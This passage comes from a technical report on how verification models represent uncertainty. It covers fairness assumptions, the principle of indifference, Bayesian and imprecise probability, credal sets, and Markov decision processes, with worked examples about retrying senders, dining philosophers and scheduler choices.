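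q₁ = (1 − p) + p q₂, q₂ = (1 − p) + p q₃, q₃ = 1 − p.

The solution is q₁ = 1 − p³, which is 0.999 on the good channel and 0.003 on the bad one. Calculating it requires the value of p, which the list of successors leaves out.

*Interactive verification of Markov chains* (2012) contains a computer-checked proof that, with probability 1, a run that visits a state infinitely often also takes each of that state's outgoing arrows infinitely often. A fairness assumption about a finite chain therefore removes only a set of runs with total probability 0.

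### Fairness as a kind of size

Varacca and Völzer (2006), in *Temporal logics and model checking for fairly correct systems*, used topology to study the same agreement. They call a system fairly correct if it satisfies its specification under at least one fairness assumption. They showed that a system is fairly correct exactly when the runs that satisfy the specification form a "large" set in a topological sense, which doesn't involve probability.

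One way to picture this kind of largeness is a game in which a spoiler and a helper build a run together. The spoiler goes first, and they take turns adding a finite piece forever. A set of runs is large if the helper can always make the finished run belong to it. With the retrying sender, even if the spoiler begins with a million losses, the helper can win by adding one delivery, so the runs that deliver the message are a large set.

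Varacca and Völzer proved that an omega-regular property of a finite-state system is a large set exactly when it has probability 1, provided the probability of each possible step never falls below some fixed positive number. Checking that such a system is fairly correct is therefore no harder, in computational complexity, than checking that it is correct.

The two notions differ for other properties. Suppose the sender never runs out of messages. By the law of large numbers, the share of lost copies then tends to 10% with probability 1 on the good channel and probability 0 on the bad one, although the supports are identical. The runs with this property do not form a large set, because the spoiler can keep adding longer and longer strings of losses. A finite automaton cannot check the property, because it would have to count without limit.

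### No number and no deadline

Fairness rules out only infinite runs. However many copies the channel has lost, the next may arrive, so every finite string of losses is the beginning of some fair run. If a user requires delivery within ten attempts, the verifier rejects the sender with or without the fairness assumption, and gives ten losses in a row as the counterexample. The probability of that sequence is one in ten billion on the good channel and 99% on the bad one.

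*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) distinguishes proving that a program stops with probability 1 from finding bounds on the probability that it stops. Fairness can replace probabilities only in the first kind of proof, but an engineer whose system has to meet a deadline usually needs a bound.

*Finitary Fairness* (Alur and Henzinger, 1998) proposes a stronger assumption, that each run has some limit on how long it can put off an available choice. The limit is unknown and may differ from run to run, so there is still no fixed deadline. A channel that loses messages at random doesn't satisfy even this assumption. If it carries an endless supply of messages, then with probability 1 it will eventually lose ten copies in a row, eventually a hundred, and so on without limit.

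A fairness assumption can also be false. Van Glabbeek (2019), in *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems*, warns that researchers often need such assumptions to prove that something eventually happens, but that in many situations they lead to false conclusions. For example, if someone has cut the cable, the sender will retry forever, yet an engineer who assumes fairness can still prove that the message arrives.

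### Infinitely many states

The agreement between fairness and probability 1 also depends on the model having finitely many states. A queue of requests at a server, for example, has infinitely many states if it has no maximum length. When the queue is empty, the next event is an arrival. Otherwise, the next event is an arrival with probability u, which lengthens the queue by one, or a completion with probability 1 − u, which shortens it by one. This model is a random walk, and its states have the same arrows for every u strictly between 0 and 1.

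Suppose one request is waiting, and let r be the probability that the queue is ever empty again. If the next event is a completion, the queue is empty at once. If it is an arrival, two requests are waiting and the queue has to get shorter by one twice, each time with probability r. This gives

r = (1 − u) + u r².

The equation has the solutions r = 1 and r = (1 − u)/u. The smaller solution is correct, because the probability that the queue empties within k events starts at zero and rises with k but never exceeds that solution. The queue empties with probability 1 if u is 0.4 or 0.5, 2/3 if u is 0.6, and 1/9 if u is 0.9. So even whether it empties with probability 1 depends on u, which the arrows do not contain.

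A fairness assumption does not rule out the run where requests only arrive. In that run the queue has length 1, then 2, then 3, and no state repeats. No choice is available infinitely often, so the run is fair. The verifier therefore has to report that the queue may never empty, even when u is 0.4 and the probability that it never empties is 0.

Fairness can also err in the other direction, by making an outcome look certain when it is not. *When are Stochastic Transition Systems Tameable?* (2017) describes a chain in which the probability of moving to a particular state is 1/3 at the first step, 1/9 at the next, 1/27 after that, and so on. A radio link that deteriorates with each attempt could behave like this. The probability that every attempt fails is

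(1 − 1/3) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/27) × …,

which is about 0.56. An engineer who models the link with the four states of the retrying sender puts all the attempts into the single state *sending*. Under a fairness assumption the verifier then proves that the message arrives, although more than half of all messages never do. *On fairness and randomness* investigates which probabilities guarantee fair behaviour, generalising the earlier condition that they stay above a fixed positive number. The deteriorating link violates that condition.

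Physical quantities such as position and speed raise a further difficulty because they vary continuously. If a disturbance can push a vehicle to any point in an interval, each exact point has probability 0. The vehicle cannot visit every point infinitely often, so the usual fairness assumption makes no sense. *Topological Fairness in Continuous-State Systems* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies fairness to small regions instead. If a region lies within the set of possible successors infinitely often, the run must visit it infinitely often. The paper proves that the systems it studies, in which a random disturbance is added at each step, behave this way with probability 1 under any distribution with the same support.

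In one example from Nazeri and colleagues, the next position is always between −1 and 1, and the goal is to land between 0 and 0.5. An opponent could choose −1 every time, but that run is unfair, so under fairness the system reaches the goal. In another example, the system starts at 0 and moves by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.5 at each step, and the target lies between 0.5 and 2. The system drifts upwards by 0.2 per step on average, and no step is long enough to jump over the target, so it reaches the target with probability 1. But a run that always moves by −0.1 never reaches the target and is still fair, because it leaves every bounded region for good after finitely many steps. They point out that the drift depends on the relative likelihoods of the steps, so no fairness condition based only on the support can capture it.

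### The dining philosophers

Randomness can also make a problem solvable. *On the Advantages of Free Choice* (Lehmann and Rabin, 1981) shows this with Dijkstra's puzzle about processes that share resources. Several philosophers sit at a round table, with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. A hungry philosopher needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat and can pick up only one at a time. Lehmann and Rabin wanted a program that prevents deadlock, where somebody is hungry but nobody ever eats again. All philosophers had to follow the same program from the same starting state, without a central coordinator.

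No deterministic program can do this. Suppose the philosophers take turns, each performing one small action per round. They start in the same state and follow the same rules, so they are in the same state as each other at the end of every round. If one of them held two chopsticks at the end of a round, all of them would, but that would take twice as many chopsticks as there are, so nobody ever eats.

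Lehmann and Rabin's solution is to let each hungry philosopher toss a coin:

1. Choose left or right at random, with equal probability.
2. Wait until the chopstick on that side is free, and pick it up.
3. If the other chopstick is free, pick it up and eat. Otherwise put the first one down and go back to step 1.

They proved that deadlock then has probability 0 for any order in which the philosophers act, as long as each gets infinitely many turns. Even an opponent who chooses the order and sees every past toss cannot cause a deadlock, provided the opponent does not know future tosses.

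An open choice cannot replace the coin. If the program said only "pick up either chopstick first", an implementer could refine this to "always pick up the left one first", which is deterministic and therefore fails. Assuming that each philosopher separately chooses fairly is not enough to fix this. All the philosophers could choose left, fail, all choose right, fail, and repeat this forever, and each would still choose both sides infinitely often. A fairness assumption about the state of the whole table does exclude this run, because the table is infinitely often in the state where one philosopher has just chosen left and the next is about to choose, but the next never chooses right from that state.

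The result about supports also holds for finite systems in which a scheduler makes some of the choices, so a biased coin would prevent deadlock too, though it might take much longer. If five philosophers toss at the same time, a fair coin sends them all to the same side with probability 1/16, while a coin that comes up left 99.9% of the time does so with probability 0.995.

Lehmann and Rabin showed that, even with the coin, an opponent who controls the order in which the philosophers act can starve all but one of them with probability 1. They therefore added signals by which neighbours can tell who is hungry and who ate last, and proved that with the new program every hungry philosopher eventually eats, again with probability 1. *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* (Herescu and Palamidessi, 2001) showed that both programs fail for some arrangements of philosophers and chopsticks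 other than the round table, and proposed a program that uses random priorities instead.

Any model of this protocol needs probabilities for the coins, but nobody knows how likely each order of moves is. A case study for the probabilistic model checker PRISM represents the protocol as a Markov decision process, which leaves the order open and gives each side of the coin a probability of one half.

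## Why not give every possible successor the same probability?

Modellers who don't know how likely each successor is could give them all the same probability. *Sending* has two successors, so *delivered* and *lost* would each get probability 1/2. Modellers could then calculate quantities that a list of successors doesn't determine. For example, the sender would need two transmissions per message on average, and a sender that gives up after three losses would abandon one message in eight.

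Giving every possible successor the same probability follows the principle of indifference, which holds that if we know no reason to favour one of several alternatives, each has the same probability. The rule is at least as old as Laplace, who defined the probability of an event as the number of equally possible cases in which it occurs, divided by the number of all such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the name comes from Keynes, who criticised the rule.

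### Splitting one state into two

Suppose the engineers record why a copy is lost by replacing *lost* with two states, *lost to noise* and *lost to congestion*, each with an arrow back to *sending*. *Sending* now has three successors, so the probability of *delivered* falls to 1/3. If they instead split *delivered* into prompt and late delivery, the probability of delivery rises to 2/3. The probability changes even though the channel is the same in all three models and the engineers have learned nothing about how often it loses a copy.

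| Successors of *sending* | Probability of delivery | Average transmissions | Probability of three losses in a row | Are three losses in a row possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delivered, lost | 1/2 | 2 | 12.5% | yes |
| delivered, lost to noise, lost to congestion | 1/3 | 3 | 29.6% | yes |
| delivered promptly, delivered late, lost | 2/3 | 1.5 | 3.7% | yes |

The non-deterministic answer, in the last column, never changes. If we merge the two kinds of loss again, every run of the detailed model becomes a run of the original, and every run of the original comes from at least one detailed run. The two models therefore agree on every property that does not mention the kind of loss.

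Parallel processes cause the same problem. If all 20 interleavings of two three-step processes are equally likely, process A finishes before B starts with probability 1/20. If instead each process is equally likely to take the next step while both have steps left, the probability is 1/8, because A only has to be chosen for the first three steps. The result therefore depends on whether equal probabilities are assigned to whole interleavings or to the choices at each step.

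Fine argued in 1973 that if we are truly ignorant about a set of alternatives, we are also ignorant about its subdivisions, yet the principle of indifference gives different probabilities depending on how we divide them. A continuous quantity doesn't even have a finite list of alternatives to start from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2 if we spread the probability evenly over side lengths, 1/4 over face areas, and 1/8 over volumes.

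Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by requiring the same probabilities in any two problems where our knowledge is the same, then looking for an assignment that stays the same under every equivalent rewording. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel argues that such paradoxes can be resolved only by showing that the problem is well posed, as Jaynes tried to do, or by separating the different problems that share its wording. Shackel concludes that Marinoff's attempt to separate them fails.

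Giving every possibility the same probability works for a prize behind one of three doors, where the possibilities are clearly symmetric. The states of a formal model have no such symmetry, because their number depends on how much detail the modeller chose to include.

### Knowing the odds and not knowing them

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three cases by how we can arrive at a probability. We can calculate the probability of rolling a six with a perfect die. An insurer can estimate the probability of a fire by counting how many similar buildings have burned. Neither method works for a manufacturer considering a large extension to a factory, because there are too few similar cases to count. Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

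Knight thought we can assign equal probabilities to heads and tails because we know there is no reason to expect one over the other. We don't know this about the outcomes of an untested channel; we merely lack a reason to favor any of them.

Knight conceded that someone who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls, and has to bet on one draw, must in practice treat the colours as equally likely. In an isolated decision, whether the uncertainty is measurable does not affect how the person acts. But a verifier's proof is meant to cover every message on every channel the sender will ever use, so it is not an isolated decision.

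Uncertainty can be aleatoric, arising from randomness in the world, or epistemic, arising from lack of knowledge. Parker, in lectures on Markov decision processes, adds that more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty in the philosophers' coin tosses is aleatoric. The countdown from 1,000 contains no randomness, so uncertainty about whether the counter is *positive* or *zero* is purely epistemic, and looking at the counter would resolve it. A channel with random losses at an unknown rate involves both kinds.

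*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) equates aleatoric uncertainty with risk and epistemic uncertainty with Knight's unmeasurable kind. The match is imperfect, because testing can reduce some epistemic uncertainty, whereas *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) describes Knightian uncertainty as "irreducible ambiguity". Ten thousand test messages would reveal a good deal about a steady channel, but much less about an attacker who changes tactics after the test.

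Two arrows out of a state look the same in all these cases, and they never imply that anything random happens there.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians hold that a rational person has a probability for every uncertain event, but most do not derive it by counting alternatives. De Finetti required only that the probabilities obey the laws of probability and that people update them correctly on new evidence. A Bayesian who gives *delivered* probability 1/2 can therefore keep that probability after the split and give each kind of loss 1/4, so the failure of the principle of indifference is no argument against the Bayesian position.

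De Finetti also argued that people need such numbers. Define an engineer's degree of belief in an event as the price at which the engineer would either buy or sell a bet that pays €1 if the event happens. Suppose the engineer prices bets on *delivered* and *lost* at 40 cents each. An opponent can buy both for 80 cents and collect €1 whatever the channel does. If the prices are 60 cents each, the opponent can sell both for €1.20 and pay out only €1. Only prices that add up to €1 avoid a certain loss. In general, an opponent can guarantee a profit exactly when the prices break the laws of probability.

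Savage reached a similar conclusion in 1954 without fixed betting prices. He started from a person's preferences among actions and assumed that they follow certain rules of consistency. Transitivity, for example, requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Completeness requires that, for any two actions, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Savage proved that anyone who follows all the rules chooses as if maximising expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by one particular probability distribution. People who reject probabilities must therefore break one of the rules or act as if they had probabilities.

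Bayesians can also point out that the starting probabilities soon stop mattering. *Learning Probabilities* (2019) credits Savage with the idea that repeated updating leads to the true probability whatever the starting point. A simple version of Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary observation of each possible outcome to the data. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies have arrived, the estimated probability of delivery is 9,001/10,002 with two successors and 9,001/10,003 with three. The estimates were 1/2 and 1/3 before any data, and they now differ by less than 0.0001. Convergence requires a stable channel and a starting distribution that does not exclude the true rate.

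Bayesians also object that worst-case reasoning gives a one-in-a-billion outcome the same weight as a likely one. For example, the verifier rejects the good channel and the bad one for the same reason.

Engineers also do not include every possibility in a model. They leave out a meteorite strike on the processor, for example, because they think it is too unlikely to matter. A Bayesian can fairly say that this is a probability judgement and that it would be better to write it down.

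### Using a set of distributions

Imprecise probability answers these arguments by keeping probabilities but no longer requiring a single distribution. The standard reference is Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. A credal set contains every distribution the modeller considers possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest.

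De Finetti assumed that a person would buy or sell a given bet at the same price. An engineer who knows nothing about a channel can refuse to pay anything for a bet on *delivered* and refuse to sell one for less than €1. No opponent can make this engineer lose money, even though no single probability gives both prices.

The reply to Savage is that rational preferences need not be complete. Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being undecided, and we can test the difference by adding a cent to one option. The cent settles the choice for someone who is indifferent, but someone undecided between bets on two unfamiliar channels may remain undecided.

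In Ellsberg's 1961 problem, many people make choices that no single distribution can explain. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the opposite. With a credal set, red has probability 1/3 and blue anything from 0 to 2/3, so people who dislike unknown odds can consistently make both choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest another explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having an advantage.

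Credal sets also arise when engineers know the probabilities of some events but not how the events are related. For example, the individual error rates of the three voting sensors give a credal set in which the probability that the majority errs ranges from 0 to 0.015.

### Non-determinism as the largest credal set

We can now express a non-deterministic choice in the language of probability. Let X be the set of successors of a state, and let C be the set of all distributions that give X total probability 1. Let A be any event, such as "the next state is safe". There are two cases:

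- If A contains all of X, every distribution in C gives A probability 1, so its lower probability is 1.
- If some successor x lies outside A, then C includes the distribution that puts all its probability on x. This gives A probability 0, so its lower probability is 0.

Likewise, the upper probability of A is 1 if at least one successor lies in A, and 0 otherwise. A demonic choice guarantees A exactly when the lower probability of A is 1, and an angelic choice can achieve A exactly when the upper probability is 1. If we replace successors with whole runs, a property holds on every run exactly when its lower probability is 1. The highest expected cost over all distributions in C is the cost of the worst successor, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

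Splitting *lost* in two does no harm here. With two successors or three, the probability of *delivered* can be anything from 0 to 1.

A single distribution is the other extreme, where lower and upper probabilities coincide. Most engineering knowledge lies in between:

| What the modeller knows about each copy | Credal set | Probability that the first three copies are lost |
|---|---|---|
| the channel loses it with probability 0.1 | one distribution | 0.001 |
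| the channel loses it with probability 0.05 to 0.2 | every distribution within the bounds | 0.000125 to 0.008 |
| it may arrive or be lost | every distribution | 0 to 1 |

The first two rows assume that the stated odds apply regardless of what happened to earlier copies. Interval MDPs place bounds like those in the second row on every transition. Credal sets are usually convex, which means they contain every mixture of their members. Researchers use convex sets to define programs that combine unknown choices with known probabilities.

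The last row represents more uncertainty than an unknown loss rate does. With any fixed loss rate below 1, the message eventually arrives with probability 1. The set of all distributions over runs also includes channels that get worse with each attempt and channels that never deliver. So if an engineer knows that the rate is constant, the arrows do not express that knowledge.

Someone who starts with the largest credal set also can't learn from evidence. Suppose the channel is either the good one, which loses 10% of copies, or the bad one, which loses 99.9%. A Bayesian who starts at even odds and sees one copy arrive gives the good channel probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.001), or 99.9%. Someone who starts with every probability from 0 to 1 for the good channel still has every probability from 0 to 1, because updating leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and maps the probabilities between them onto that same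 range. Likewise, the non-deterministic model keeps its arrow to *lost* even after a million deliveries.

Walley accepted this and called such models "rather trivial", but pointed out that a model can learn if its set of probabilities is slightly smaller than the largest. If the starting probability of the good channel is between 0.01 and 0.99, one delivery raises the lower bound to 0.90.

### Deciding between the extremes

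Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, study what to do with such a set. In their example, a robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down a flight of stairs. If the stairs were ten feet high, one cake is broken, which the client will accept. If they were fifteen feet high, ten are broken, which the client won't. The robot can continue, go back for new cakes, or open the container and check:

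| Action | One broken | Ten broken |
|---|---|---|
| continue | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| go back | 0 | 0 |
| check | 5,001 | −4,999 |

If both heights are equally likely, checking has the highest expected value by a small margin. It is the best choice only while the probability of one broken cake is between 0.4999 and 0.5001. The robot should go back if the probability is lower and continue if it is higher. Ignorance about the stairs can't justify such a precise probability.

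If the robot reasons from the worst case, it doesn't need the arbitrary number, and it goes back. But suppose a passer-by truthfully reports that the first 990 cakes are good. That report is about 10²¹ times as likely if one cake is broken as if ten are. If the robot updates each of its two distributions separately, both remain in the set, and it still goes back under the worst-case rule. The Bayesian objection about tiny probabilities is right in this case.

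Halpern and Leung solve this by giving each distribution a weight, which falls when the distribution makes the observations unlikely. The robot then compares actions by regret, the difference between what an action yields and what the best action would have yielded. For each action, it multiplies the expected regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight and takes the worst result. With no information, both weights are 1, and the worst regrets are 10,000 for continuing, 10,000 for going back and 4,999 for checking, so the robot checks. If it learns that the first 100 cakes are good, the weight of the ten-cake hypothesis drops to about 0.39. The worst regret for continuing then falls to about 3,900, so the robot continues.

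This rule gives the Bayesian answer when there is a single distribution. With all distributions at equal weight, it gives the same answer as minimising worst-case regret without any probabilities. If one stable process generates the observations, the weights gradually concentrate on the distributions closest to the truth, and the rule approaches the Bayesian one.

Sets of distributions, or credal sets, can still lead to poor decisions if people judge choices one at a time. In an example based on Elga's work, bet A loses €10 if a coin of unknown bias lands heads and wins €15 if it lands tails, and bet B does the reverse. Someone who looks only at the worst case of each bet refuses both, although accepting both guarantees €5. Chandler showed, as did Sahlin and Weirich, that some decision rules for credal sets require accepting at least one bet. A verifier that checks a complete plan would also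 find the guaranteed €5, because it occurs on every run.

### People in a safety proof

Dalrymple and colleagues take up the same dispute in their proposal for proving AI systems safe. They ask for a world model that handles both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and they consider doing this satisfactorily a key challenge. They suggest inferring a distribution over possible theories for the parts of the world that developers can learn from data, and using non-determinism for human behaviour.

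Their reason is that people are too complicated. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and they note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. A set of possible behaviours can stay readable because it does not predict which one will occur.

In a footnote they say they mean non-determinism as in automata theory, not as a synonym for "probabilistic". The comparison is slightly misleading because an automaton accepts its input if one run succeeds, while they require the verifier to check the safety specification for *every* behaviour in the set, which is the demonic reading. They also allow each behaviour to be random, such as that of a person who crosses a robot's path with some fixed probability.

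How useful the proof is depends on where the modeller draws the boundary of the set. If people around a household robot may move in any way at any speed, almost no useful robot will pass. If the set includes only walking adults, the proof does not cover a running child. Halpern and Leung criticise credal sets for the same sharp boundary between what is possible and what is not.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this by putting a probability on the whole model being wrong. If that probability is at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound shrinks as n grows, so the guarantee weakens over long periods.

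For the mathematics, they cite Halpern and Leung (Halpern is also one of their co-authors) and a 2021 work by Kosoy on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making under Knightian uncertainty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements this theory in learning agents. Like other methods based on credal sets, this one scores an action by its lowest expected value over a set of models, but here each model consists of a probabilistic part and a constant that is added to the expected value. In infra-Bayesian theory, this constant can include the value of outcomes that the agent's observations have ruled out, so that a plan that was best at the start remains best after the agent updates.

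## How can one model contain both unknown choices and known probabilities?

Many systems, like the dining philosophers' protocol, contain both kinds of uncertainty. A Markov decision process, or MDP, represents both by leaving the choice of action open and giving each action a probability distribution over possible next states.

### An unknown action, then a known distribution

Parker defines an MDP as a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions and a function P, where P(s, a, t) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state t. For each s and a, these probabilities add up over all t to 1 if a is available in s and to 0 otherwise.

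Suppose the network now sends each copy of the retrying sender's message over one of two channels. The good channel loses a copy with probability 0.1 and the weak one with probability 0.3. The engineers measured both rates, but they don't know how the network picks a channel. The state *sending* therefore has two actions:

- *good* leads to *delivered* with probability 0.9 and to *lost* with probability 0.1;
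- *weak* leads to *delivered* with probability 0.7 and to *lost* with probability 0.3.

A scheduler is a rule that settles these choices by assigning an action, or a distribution over actions, to every possible history of states and actions. Once we fix a scheduler, no unknown choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. The states of this chain are histories, because the scheduler may choose different actions in the same MDP state at different times. For example, under the scheduler "good channel first, weak channel afterwards", *sending* has a loss rate of 0.1 on the first attempt and 0.3 on later ones. If a scheduler is memoryless, meaning its choice depends only on the current state, the chain needs no more states than the MDP.

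The scheduler may stand for a load-balancing program, an attacker, or a mixture of causes that nobody has looked into. It doesn't have to correspond to any part of the real network.

Segala's probabilistic automaton, introduced in 1995, is closely related to the MDP. In an MDP, a state and an action determine one distribution, whereas Segala's automaton allows several distributions for the same action. Varacca and Winskel, in *Distributing probability over nondeterminism*, use a simplified version without action names, in which each state has a set of distributions. This automaton is a Markov chain if every set contains exactly one distribution, and an ordinary transition system if every distribution puts all its probability on one successor.

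### Minimum and maximum probability

In an MDP, the probability of an event depends on the scheduler, so verifiers calculate the minimum and maximum probabilities over all schedulers.

Suppose the sender has three attempts. The message fails to arrive only if all three copies are lost, so the probability of delivery depends on how many of them use the weak channel:

| Copies on the weak channel | Probability that all three are lost | Probability of delivery |
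|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.973 |

A scheduler may also pick channels at random. If it tosses a fair coin before each attempt, delivery has probability 0.992. If it tosses once and keeps the same channel for all three attempts, the probability is 0.986. Random choices only average the values in the table, so no scheduler can get below 0.973 or above 0.999. The engineers can promise a delivery rate of at least 97.3% without knowing how the network picks channels.

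The usual language for such promises is PCTL, or probabilistic computation tree logic. Hansson and Jonsson published it for Markov chains in 1994, and Bianco and de Alfaro extended it to models with non-deterministic choices in 1995. PCTL adds an operator P with a bound to temporal logic. The formula

P≥0.97 [F≤5 *delivered*]

requires that the run reaches *delivered* within five steps with probability at least 0.97. Five steps allow three attempts, because the sender needs one step to return from *lost* after each of the first two losses. In an MDP, the formula must hold for every scheduler, so the verifier compares the bound with the minimum, 0.973, and accepts. It rejects the same formula with a bound of 0.99, and its counterexample is a scheduler, the one that always picks the weak channel. But it also rejects the claim that the probability is always *below* 0.99, since the maximum is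 0.999.

A PCTL formula can also contain other PCTL formulas. *Verified Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Parker, 2025) gives the example of an airbag that must, with probability at least 0.999, deploy within two time units of a trigger. This requirement has to hold from every state where the trigger occurs, however unlikely that state is.

Parker also describes an analysis of how two Bluetooth devices find each other. The devices hop between 32 frequencies and wait for random times, with known probabilities, to avoid collisions. The starting positions of their two clocks are unknown, which gives 17,179,869,184 initial configurations. The model checker PRISM calculated the worst-case expected time over all these configurations, and its results revealed flaws in an earlier, simpler analysis done by hand.

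### Value iteration

With n attempts, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign channels to copies, so listing them soon becomes impractical. Value iteration avoids this by working backwards from the end. Let mₖ be the minimum probability of delivery when the sender has k attempts left. With no attempts left it is zero, so m₀ = 0. Otherwise the scheduler picks the worse of two options:

mₖ = min(0.9 + 0.1 mₖ₋₁, 0.7 + 0.3 mₖ₋₁).

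The first step gives m₁ = min(0.9, 0.7) = 0.7. The second gives m₂ = min(0.97, 0.91) = 0.91, and the third gives m₃ = min(0.991, 0.973) = 0.973, as in the table. Replacing min with max gives the maximum values, which are 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. Each further attempt needs only one more comparison.

For any MDP, let xₖ(s) be the minimum probability of reaching a goal from state s within k steps. It is always 1 if s is a goal. For other states, x₀(s) = 0 and

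xₖ(s) = min over actions a of Σₜ P(s, a, t) · xₖ₋₁(t).

If there is no deadline, the answer is the limit of these values as k grows.

The best action can depend on how much time is left. In an example from Parker, a robot tries to reach a goal on a small grid. From its starting square, *south* moves the robot to the goal with probability 0.4, to a side square with probability 0.1 and to a dead end with probability 0.5. *East* moves it to the side square with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it where it is. From the side square, the robot's best move reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in failure.

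With one step left, *east* gives 0 and *south* gives 0.4. With two steps left, *south* gives 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.45, but *east* gives 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.46. The value of *east* rises to 0.484 with three steps left and 0.4936 with four, and approaches 0.5 as the number of steps grows. A robot with a deadline should therefore go east until its last step, then south, so it has to count its steps. Without a deadline it should always go east. In general, when there is no deadline, some memoryless scheduler without random choices achieves the maximum probability of reaching a goal, and another achieves the minimum.

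Value iteration without a deadline needs a rule for when to stop. Many programs stop when the values hardly change from one step to the next, but the result can then be far from the true value. On the bad channel from earlier in the report, which loses 99.9% of copies, the first attempt raises the probability of delivery from 0 to 0.001. A program that stops at changes below 0.01 would report 0.001, although the message eventually arrives with probability 1. Verifiers can catch this case by first searching the arrows for states whose value must be 0 or 1. For values in between, they can use linear programming, which gives exact answers but probably scales less well to large models.

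Whether to minimise or maximise depends on who makes the choices. An engineer who designs the robot can pick its moves and wants the maximum, while an engineer who cannot control the network has to plan for the minimum. A model with both sorts of choice, such as one in which a robot shares its grid with another robot that it doesn't control, is a stochastic game. Value iteration then takes the maximum in states where the first robot moves and the minimum in states where the second one does.

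### When the scheduler sees too much

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a player then guesses how it landed. The MDP assigns probability 1/2 to each side but no probabilities to the guesses. After the toss, it is in the state *heads* or the state *tails*, and the player can guess heads or tails in either state.

A scheduler chooses based on the whole history, which here includes the toss. One scheduler always names the side that came up and another always names the opposite side, so the verifier's bounds on the probability of a correct guess are 0 and 1. But if the player can't see the coin, any guess is right with probability 1/2.

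The model over-approximates the real situation because it includes schedulers that no real player could follow. Bounds that hold for all schedulers are still valid, but they may be too wide to be useful. For instance, if a program draws a random four-digit code and the scheduler plays the attacker, the verifier gives the attacker a probability of 1 of guessing the code on the first attempt, but the true probability is 1/10,000.

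Modellers can often solve this by changing the order of events. If the player guesses before the toss, the scheduler has no result to base its choice on, so every scheduler is right with probability 1/2. The change is legitimate because nobody looks at the coin before the guess. Lehmann and Rabin made the same distinction in the dining philosophers problem, where the scheduler may see past tosses but not future ones.

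A task-scheduling example in Parker's course material applies this idea to time. Two processors have to complete six tasks, and a multiplication takes two, three or four time units, each with probability 1/3. If the model drew this duration when the task started, the scheduler could base its decisions on it. The model instead makes the random choice as the task finishes. After two time units, the task is complete with probability 1/3. If it isn't, it is complete after the third unit with probability 1/2, and otherwise after the fourth. Each duration still has probability 1/3, but the scheduler has no access to the exact duration until the task is over.

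The best scheduler starts with a fixed plan and changes it if a task finishes unexpectedly early or late. This reduces the expected time for all six tasks to 12.226 picoseconds, from 13.1852 for schedules designed for fixed durations, and hardly changes the expected energy use. In an extended version with a third processor that is faster but sometimes fails, one optimal schedule gives this processor the first task and uses it again only if that task succeeds. The scheduler responds to a failure because it changes how much work and time remain, not because it reveals that the processor is unreliable, since the failure rate is fixed and known.

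Reordering doesn't help if a hidden fact affects what happens before the fact becomes visible. Modellers can then use a partially observable MDP, in which several states may look the same and the scheduler must follow the same rule after identical histories of observations. In the guessing game, *heads* and *tails* would look the same, so the scheduler has to make the same guess in both, or guess at random with the same probabilities.

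Limiting the scheduler to partial observations makes the model more realistic but harder to analyze. The best choice depends on the scheduler's belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the system might be in. Even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs. A program can solve an ordinary MDP in polynomial time. For partially observable MDPs without a deadline, Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always decide whether some scheduler reaches the goal with more than a given probability. A deadline makes the question decidable, but the number of observation histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

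### Why sets and distributions do not combine

Engineers build large models from small parts, and they expect that running three parts in sequence gives the same result whether they first combine the first two or the last two. Varacca and Winskel show that the obvious way of combining sets with distributions breaks this rule. Their example has three commands:

1. Set X to 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin.
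2. Set X to 0.
3. Set X to 0 or 1 by an unknown choice.

The obvious way to run one program after another is to pick, for each value that X may have after the first program, one of the distributions that the second allows. If we first combine commands 1 and 2, X is certainly 0 whatever the coin shows. Command 3 then gives two possible distributions, "certainly 0" and "certainly 1".

If we combine commands 2 and 3 first, we get a program that allows the same two distributions, "certainly 0" and "certainly 1", from any starting value. When we put the coin toss in front, X may be 0 or 1 after the toss, and we may pick a different distribution for each value. This adds a third distribution, in which X ends as 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. The choice can depend on the coin in this grouping but not in the other.

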